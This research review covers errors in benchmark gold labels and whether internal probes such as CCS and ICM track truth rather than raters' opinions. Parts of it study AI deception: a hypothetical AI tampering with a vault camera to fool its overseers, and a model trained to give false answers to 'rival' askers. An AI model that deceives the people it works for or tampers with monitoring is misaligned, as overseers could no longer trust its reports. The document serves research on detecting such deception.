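RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use it to test whether a model can tell letters from memos, invoices and 13 other kinds of document. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) describe checking every label by hand. The original release did not define its categories, so they wrote definitions first. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years deciding whether each page fitted its category, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about.

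About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the others belonged in a different one. The errors were concentrated in some categories. Among pages marked "letter", 31% of the labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% among résumés. When the reviewers moved a letter to another category, they chose "memo" 84% of the time. Some of these corrections depend on how Larson and Leach separated letters from memos, a boundary they describe as often unclear. The reviewers could also see the label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

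Models trained on the collection learned its errors. The most accurate published model scored 98.8%, so it disagreed with the labels on only 1.2% of pages. If about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, it must have reproduced almost nine in ten of the wrong ones.

This also defeats confident learning, a common automatic method for finding label errors. It trains a model on the labels and flags items whose labels the model rates as improbable. Larson and Leach tried it with 11 models on the 40,000 test pages, and each model found less than a quarter of the labels that the reviewers had called wrong or doubtful. The most accurate model found the fewest, about a tenth. It estimated that 2.0% of the labels were bad, compared with 11.8% in the manual review. A probe fitted to contaminated gold labels would have the same weakness, so a close fit between the probe and the labels is not evidence that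 the labels are correct.

### A medical benchmark with labels from GPT-4

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can read a patient's notes and compute a standard medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. To make the answer key, it used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each set of notes and scripts to turn those facts into a score.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test questions. Five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recomputed each score with web search and a calculator, without seeing the original label. At least four copies had to agree on a new label, and the model could also answer that the notes were insufficient. The researchers concluded that at least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes.

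A newer model can repeat an older one's mistakes, so Ye and colleagues then had three physicians work out 50 of the scores on which the two labels differed most, without seeing either label. The physicians agreed with the new label 74% of the time and with the original 20% of the time. These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because the sample was chosen for disagreement. Only one physician judged each question, so the study doesn't show how often two physicians would have agreed.

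Recent models' measured accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points lower with the original labels than with the new ones. Some of that difference could come from mistakes that Gemini shares with the tested models. But a model rewarded in training for matching the new labels did 13.5 points better on the physicians' answers than one rewarded for matching the originals, so the new labels must be closer to the physicians' judgement in general.

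### MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. A December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance found far fewer. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

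Those 63 errors are 1.2% of the questions, but this is a minimum. Checking only disputed questions can't reveal a wrong answer that the models repeat, whether they memorised it or made the same mistake themselves. Other automatic methods also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs, computed from the probabilities that models give to each option, on 373 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed. The experts had marked nine questions as flawed, and each sign found only two to four of them.

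*Lie to Me* says GPQA Diamond's error rate is substantially lower than MMLU's but gives no figure. A high model score does limit how often the key can be wrong while the model is right. If a model matches the key on 96.3% of questions, this can happen on at most 3.7% of them. The score doesn't limit how many mistakes the model and the key share.

The most extensive of the three audits, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and a team of internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Another 1,143 were revised after two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the remaining 689 stayed unresolved.

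This doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong, because some revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, and an unresolved question may be sound. But on questions where the audit changed the wording or the answer, models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%.

The models' own attempts were used to help find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, so the new answer key may have moved closer to the answers that models tend to give. The team also worked at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although Qwen3-Max gained about as much from the corrections as most of its competitors. Artificial Analysis now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and that version may have a different error rate.

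### How the raters' mistakes get into the key

Gold labels can most simply come to share the raters' mistakes when the people who provide them have the same gaps in their knowledge. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, including factual accuracy. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing the subject well enough to judge. An AI judge caught the mistake, but a gold label based on the 12 people's scores would have been wrong.

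The same risk applies to QuALITY's untimed readers. Extra time lets them correct hasty mistakes, but not a misreading that most people share. The risk also applies to test suites whose authors forget the same inputs as the raters. GPQA's specialists are better protected because they know things that its non-experts don't, though specialists in one field can also share a misconception.

Gold labels can also pick up mistakes when the person who sets them has already seen a model's answer. In Dong and colleagues' study, one researcher set the final scores after reading the 12 people's ratings, their discussion and the AI judge's comments. As a check, the researchers computed a consensus from the ratings the 12 people gave before seeing any AI output, leaving out the highest and lowest rating for each item. The table gives the judge's average error on a five-point scale. The judge normally ran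 on a Gemini model, and the researchers later ran it on a GPT model too.

| Version of the judge | Error against the researcher's scores | Error against the consensus without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, whose comments the researcher had read | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The Gemini version looks almost twice as accurate as the GPT version when measured against the researcher's scores, but about equally accurate when measured against the consensus. So reading the Gemini version's comments probably drew the researcher towards its scores.

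Some of that movement was justified, since the Gemini version was right about meiosis and the consensus was not. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 scores where the judge may have identified something the group had missed. Neither set of scores is a safe answer key, because the consensus contains the mistakes that the 12 people shared and the researcher's scores may contain the judge's. Someone could settle the point about meiosis by checking a textbook without knowing who had raised it.

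A model can also supply the labels directly, as GPT-4 did for MedCalc-Bench. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a benchmark of 54 code directories with quality scores. Senior engineers scored only 15 of them. A model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average scored the other 39, so most of the benchmark measures agreement with that model. Wahi chose this because the alternative was no benchmark. In another project the paper describes, software that loaded human decisions about contracts reversed some of them by mistake. An automatic system for improving prompts then deleted correct rules to match the wrong labels.

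Checking the gold labels won't reveal these mistakes if the checkers assume the labels are right. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that 149 of 150 sampled questions passed review by human annotators, who could see the gold answer and were told to treat the source facts as correct. Their review shows that the questions followed the intended design, but it isn't evidence that 99% of the answers are true.

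### Errors shared across models

An experimenter might hope to avoid human misconceptions by taking the gold labels from a language model made by a different company from the probed one. This gives less independence than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false statements and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

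FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false statements if their errors were independent. If the weaker model made every error the better one makes, both would accept 5%. At a correlation of 0.28 between their errors, both would accept about 2.3%, almost five times the rate for independent errors.

That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for probes, slightly higher than the 0.25 they found for the models' answers. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% of false statements to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between one kind of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

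Gold labels from a model can therefore share mistakes with a probe on a different model, which makes the probe look better than it is. In the 1,000-question example, suppose a model supplies the gold labels and is wrong on 60 of the questions that the raters got right. Suppose also that Signal A makes the same mistake on 48 of those 60. The raters' score falls from 70.0% to 64.0%, and A's rises from 80.0% to 83.6%. A's lead almost doubles, from 10 to 19.6 points, although its true accuracy hasn't changed.

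Consistency checks, which Gorbett and colleagues also tried, can find some shared errors without labels. A model that accepts both "5 is less than 8" and "5 is greater than 8" must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both statements share an error. But if both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the shared error.

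*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) suggests treating the answer key as one more test-taker in such checks. The check can detect when two judges and the key disagree too much for all three to be accurate, but it can't show which is wrong. It gives no warning if all three agree on a mistaken answer.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If an experimenter knows how often a checker makes mistakes, a standard formula can correct for them. Let θ be the share of answers that are really correct, s the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and α the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of answers it accepts is then

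r = sθ + α(1 − θ), which gives θ = (r − α)/(s − α).

Suppose the gold labels act as the checker in the 1,000-question example, and 60 of them are wrong at random. A correct answer matches the gold label 94% of the time and a wrong answer 6% of the time, so s = 0.94 and α = 0.06. Correcting for these errors raises Signal A's measured accuracy from 76.4% to (0.764 − 0.06)/0.88 = 80.0% and the raters' from 67.6% to 70.0%, which are the true accuracies.

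If the 60 wrong labels repeat the raters' mistakes, the correction still gives 80.0% for Signal A, because its mistakes in this example are unrelated to those in the gold labels. But the raters' measured accuracy is now 76.0%, which the correction raises to (0.76 − 0.06)/0.88 = 79.5%, almost ten points above their true accuracy.

It fails because s and α have the wrong values for the raters. The gold labels match all 700 of the raters' correct answers and 60 of their 300 wrong ones, so s is 1 and α is 0.2. With these values the formula gives (0.76 − 0.2)/0.8 = 70%, the raters' true accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that the examples used to measure s and α must be representative of the answers under evaluation. An experimenter would have to measure α on the raters' own mistakes, but a checker that shares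 those mistakes can't identify them. A small sample of the raters' answers therefore needs labels from a better source.

Even when the condition holds, the correction can be imprecise, because dividing by s − α magnifies any uncertainty in the measurements. A checker that accepts correct and wrong answers at similar rates is therefore of little use, even if its overall accuracy is high. Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but this is easy when most of the answers are correct. Using it as a checker would have taken about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of models reduced the number of human labels needed.

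### Independent sources of truth

A better solution is to take gold labels from a source that can't share the raters' mistakes. The table ranks five sources by how many kinds of mistake each excludes.

| Source | What it protects against | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fixed by construction | Mistakes by raters, experts and models | The program that builds the items has a bug |
| Formal proof checking | Faulty reasoning, in every case the statement covers | The formal statement doesn't match the question |
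| Program execution | Plausible programs that fail on a tested input | The tests miss a bug or expect the wrong output |
| Later outcomes | Opinions held when the raters judged the item | Chance, or missing outcomes |
| Blind expert panel | Influence from the raters, the signal and the existing key | Misconceptions that the experts share |

Answers fixed by construction come first because they exist before anyone judges the item. If a program writes a story in which the key is in the drawer, nobody has to decide later where the key is. But the program can still record the answer wrongly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) used a simulated household in which several containers could share one location, but the labeling software recorded only one of them. The label was wrong in 303 records. Four strong models named the container given in the text 98–99% of the time, and the original scoring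 counted those answers as mistakes. Experimenters should therefore check items where good models agree with each other but not with the constructed answer.

In formal proof checking, a small program verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A checked proof covers every case, whereas running a program tests only the chosen inputs. However, a person or a model has to translate the original question into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated question produces a wrong gold label. Having two people translate the question separately would catch some of these errors.

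Program execution also depends on the software that turns results into scores. Wahi describes an automatic optimiser that replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the scoring software gave every item a default rating of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

Later outcomes are useful for questions such as whether a tumour was malignant or whether a forecast came true. But outcomes are often missing for the items that raters misjudged. Doctors order a biopsy mainly when they suspect cancer, so if they wrongly judge a patient healthy, there may be no biopsy to reveal the mistake. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing at random which items to follow up, where that is ethical, or by waiting until the outcome is known for everyone.

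Blind expert panels come last because they replace one set of opinions with another, but they are still the only option for many questions in law and medicine. It helps to choose experts trained differently from the people who wrote the key, and to let them consult reference works. If two sources conflict, the higher one in the table should normally prevail. Wahi followed a similar rule, under which a failed mechanical check could overrule a model's approval but never the reverse.

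### Rechecking disputed items without favouring the signal

When a signal disagrees with a gold label, either could be wrong. In the contaminated example, Signal A disagrees with the gold label on 236 questions, and is right on 48 of them and wrong on 188. An experimenter who has experts recheck only these questions will favour A, because every correction raises its score. Even if the experts made no mistakes, A would score 81.2% instead of its true 80.0%, because they would never see the 12 questions on which A and the gold label are both wrong. If the experts mistakenly sided with A on a tenth of the 188, its score would reach about 83.1%.

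The experimenter should therefore mix the disputed questions with a random sample of the others. If the experts also recheck 236 of the 764 questions on which A and the gold label agree, they can expect to find about four wrong labels. Scaling up to all 764 gives an estimate of about 13, close to the actual 12. Subtracting 13 questions lowers A's corrected score from 81.2% to 79.9%.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a mixture of this kind to check the answer key of a medical benchmark. It combined 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 tested models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 got right. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, wasn't told which group a question came from or what any model had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. If it objected to the key, a second reviewer had to defend the published answer, and the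 objection stood only if that reviewer rejected the answer too. Of the 136 objections, 125 stood.

The results show why agreement between models shouldn't decide whether the answer key is wrong. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the 12 models chose the same alternative answer. The auditor upheld the objection to the key in only 59 of those cases and chose the models' answer in only 45. But the auditor was also a language model and could have shared some of the models' errors, so the study released the disputed questions for doctors to review.

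Human experts should work without seeing the key either, as the physicians did for MedCalc-Bench. Several experts should answer each question independently. In *MIRROR* (2026), five people labelled 600 items without seeing the automatic scores and were unanimous on 85.5%. When experts disagree, the experimenter can show them the competing answers in random order, with the best case for each and no indication of which came from the signal. The experimenter should also keep their original answers, because a persuasive argument can mislead experts as well as raters.

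The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how many experts must agree to change a label. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows how much depends on this. It used models to look for errors in a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. (Some of those disagreements may reflect differences in taste.)

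If the experts find that a question has no single right answer, the experimenter should remove it for the raters and every signal, not just where the removal helps one of them. Corrected labels should also apply to all of them. Publishing the scores under the original labels too, as *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* did, helps readers see how much of a signal's lead depends on the corrections.

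## Checking that the internal signal tracks truth

Reliable gold labels and realistic rater errors let an experimenter score an internal signal fairly, but the experimenter still needs a way to find that signal. A probe fitted to the raters' labels may learn their mistakes, and outside a testbed nobody has gold labels for the questions where a better signal would help most. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that need no labels on the hard items, but these can score well on ordinary benchmarks while tracking something other than the truth.

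### Probes fitted to easy items

One approach is to label only the items that people judge reliably, fit a probe to those, and apply it to harder ones. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, people label only scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, because they can follow everything it does and will notice its clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. A reporter trained on those scenes might answer truthfully about a stronger AI whose actions nobody can follow. Mallen and colleagues found some support for this approach in their quirky models, where probes fitted to easy questions mostly tracked the truth on hard ones.

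The weakness is that a reporter that only predicts people's answers would fit the easy items just as well, however many there are.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based it on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The experimenter turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", removes most of the difference due to the final word. The experimenter then fits a linear probe that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and makes this loss as small as possible:

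L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ is the score of the "No" text. The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25, so the probe can't get a low loss by scoring every text 0.5.

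Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted so that both options were equally common) and 83.7% for a probe fitted to correct labels. In another test, Burns, Ye and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

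The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no". Burns, Ye and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which still requires the correct labels. In a testbed of misled raters, this choice could invalidate the result. On the yes/no questions that raters get wrong, a signal that always follows the raters is wrong every time, so reversing it would make it look perfect. The experimenter should therefore set the direction using items that raters judge reliably, and then keep it fixed.

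### Any yes/no property fits

A deeper problem with the loss is that properties unrelated to truth can minimise it just as well, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two scores add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

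The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that fitting would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking whether film reviews were positive and randomly adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes fitted to correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

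A third version never stated Alice's opinion on the item. Its examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on companies and the right answer elsewhere, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), mostly kept giving the right answer. PCA uses the direction along which the activations vary most. In general, it made much the same predictions as CCS even though it ignores consistency, which suggests that both find whatever is most prominent in the activations.

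### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a further requirement to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Its score for a labelled dataset is

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions,

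where yᵢ is the label of item xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives to that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one mathematics problem that both have the label "true". Without this penalty, the search could raise the score by giving every item the same label.

The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape poor early choices. The researchers then prompt or fine-tune the model with the finished labels. ICM uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it isn't an internal signal in the sense used here, but it is an alternative to one.

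The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models taught with different labels, along with the accuracy of CCS probes at their best layer.

| Task | Taught with dataset labels | Taught with ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
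| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

For Alpaca, each dataset label is one crowd worker's judgement. The gender task comes closest to a testbed with mistaken raters. Each item paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer key didn't rely on guesses. Five experienced readers judged 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, while the model taught with ICM labels reached about 80%. If the model was also right on 80 of those 100 pairs, it was right on at least 20 of the 40 that the readers got wrong.

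Wen, Ankner and colleagues don't give that item-by-item comparison. An accuracy of 60% on two-option questions also suggests a good deal of guessing, so the experiment shows more clearly that the model is better than its raters than that it resists a shared mistake.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also describes a task on which ICM had to fail. Each pair of poems had only one that contained the word "sun", and that poem was labelled as better to match the taste of an imagined person who prefers poems about the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, so the model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. The same task could be used to check other methods, because a score well above chance would mean that the labels had leaked into the procedure.

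### More noticeable features, unbalanced data and unanswerable items

These benchmarks may be easier than real work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that truth is often the most prominent feature in them, that about half of the training statements are true, and that every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA, probes fitted to easy number comparisons, and several ways of prompting Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model its own labels as examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had compared simple methods of this kind with training on correct labels in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

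One experiment tested the effect of prominent features by giving the model a mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution and asking which was more correct. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. An existing remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

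Most methods also failed when the distracting feature occurred naturally. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Among the methods without correct labels for the task, only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this. These combinations failed on online comments, where most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

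Unbalanced data should hurt CCS. To remove the difference in wording between texts ending in "True" and texts ending in "False", CCS subtracts each group's average activation. If every statement in the training set is correct, every text ending in "True" is right and every text ending in "False" is wrong, so the subtraction also removes the difference in truth. CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the mathematics solutions were correct, but they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong, which this explanation doesn't predict.

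A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted to number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues add that most methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of features such as length.

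To test the methods on unanswerable items, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds alike and approaches 100% if the opinions all score close to the average for the mathematics. No method that worked without correct labels reached 60%. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, and repeated prompting classed every liberal opinion as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, and it may have led CCS to separate the two subjects.

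Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found similar overconfidence with more natural statements. They tested 16 open models on sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes often confidently classified these as true or false, and were less accurate on topics outside their training data. A probe that learned a third category, for statements that are neither true nor false given what the model has learned, did considerably better.

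Canavan and colleagues hoped to solve these problems by combining many probes, or by combining CCS with labels for easy items. Both approaches sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all the tests. The team did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so the results don't rule those out.

### Why a person's opinion can pass for the truth

A misled rater's opinion has much the same formal properties as the professor's or Alice's. A person who thinks a statement is true will think its negation is false, so the person's opinion passes the consistency test in CCS. It also passes the test in ICM, because when a person's opinions fit together, each is easy to predict from the rest. Farquhar and colleagues expect tougher consistency tests to have the same weakness. Language models learn from text by people with many different beliefs, and representing those beliefs helps them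 predict what each person will write.

Raters' opinions may be even harder to tell from the truth than the inserted opinions were. The inserted opinions were random in both experiments, so a method that followed them would fall towards 50% accuracy and the experimenter would notice. But if raters are right on 70% of items, a signal that copies them is also right on 70%, which is close to CCS's average accuracy in its original tests. The copying becomes obvious only on the items that raters got wrong.

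It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. Alice's opinion had its strongest effect when the prompt stated it, and a model trained to follow instructions showed a comparably clear effect only when the opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could also have succeeded by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the final word of the text, without representing her beliefs. The risk is therefore best established for testbeds that put someone's view in the prompt, such as those with persuasive arguments. In these testbeds, an experimenter can keep the question the same, reverse the stated view, and measure how far the signal moves, which should be very little if it tracks the truth.

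### Perfect aliasing

Labels don't necessarily solve the problem. Two quantities can have the same value on every item used to fit a probe, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. To study this, he built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
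|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If an experimenter fits one probe to the secret bit and another to the expected answer, using only conversations with allies, the two probes will be the same because their labels are identical. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer add up to 1. Each prompt also assigned new letters to the two values, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting which letter the model would write.

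Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model, until it gave every rival the wrong value. At the final layer, a probe fitted to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

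Despite the ambiguity, a probe doesn't always follow the expected answer. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit, and the ally probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on them. It also scored 1.000 at earlier layers of the models where it failed at later layers. None of these results could be predicted from the ally conversations, because the two readings can't be distinguished there.

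In a testbed, the items that raters judge correctly correspond to the ally conversations, and the items they misjudge correspond to the rival ones. The mixed probe corresponds to a ceiling probe, which someone with correct labels for only the easy items can't fit.

The perfect score is also limited evidence. The mixed probe had about 700 examples, twice as many as the ally probe, and Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size. More importantly, the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have found a copy of the input rather than a judgement about it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on one Gemma model was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version, so it didn't reproduce the main result.

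### Fitting the probe once

Refitting a probe for each experiment can also change what it measures. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of an instruction to mislead rivals, without changing its weights. When he fitted a new probe on conversations with allies for each variant, its AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe, fitted under another instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. On one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies.

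A frozen probe isn't always better. Probes fitted on stated bits and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores shows how much of a difference between conditions comes from refitting the probe.

### Knowledge already in the model's output

A probe can track the truth and still be unnecessary. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 proposed conclusions and asked whether each followed from a list of premises. Half were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964.

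The model's output scores contain much of this seemingly hidden knowledge. Before answering, the model scores "YES" and "NO", and it answers "yes" if the margin, the YES score minus the NO score, is above zero. The margin alone ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, which gives it about five sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. The answers were useless because every margin was positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered "yes".

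Villuri and colleagues therefore moved the cut-off. They chose it using 29 of the 30 logical structures in the dataset, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. If 99% of a set of commands were safe, a median cut-off would class half of the commands as malicious. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as moving the cut-off.

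| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a new cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle one's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

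The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. The advantage was larger on a task in which an ant makes two or three moves on a grid and the model checks its final position. There, the small model's margin scored 0.587 and a probe scored 0.704. Gekhman and colleagues also found that probes substantially outperformed output probabilities when models recalled facts, so how much a probe adds depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

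Moving a cut-off also corrects only a general lean towards "yes" or "no". If a persuasive argument raises the margin of a wrong answer above that of a right one, no cut-off can classify both correctly. Mistakes that models share with raters may often involve this kind of misranking, and the margin's AUROC on the rater-error subset would measure how often it happens.

### Four controls

These experiments suggest four checks on any probe that seems to do better than the raters.

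| Control | How to run it | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Output-probability baseline | Rank items by the margin between the model's possible answers, and adjust the cut-off | The model's output already contains the information |
| Answer-text-only baseline | Fit a classifier to the answer without the question or the evidence | Right and wrong answers look different |
| Held-out problem structures | Fit on some kinds of problem and test on others | The probe has learned features of particular problems |
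| One frozen probe | Fit once, then apply the same probe to every condition | Refitting has changed what the probe measures |

The probe should beat the output baseline on the rater-error subset, not just on the whole dataset, and the difference needs its own confidence interval. Villuri and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling whole logical structures, since items with the same structure aren't independent. At 8 billion parameters, the interval for the probe's advantage ran from about 0.000 to 0.019, so the advantage was barely distinguishable from zero.

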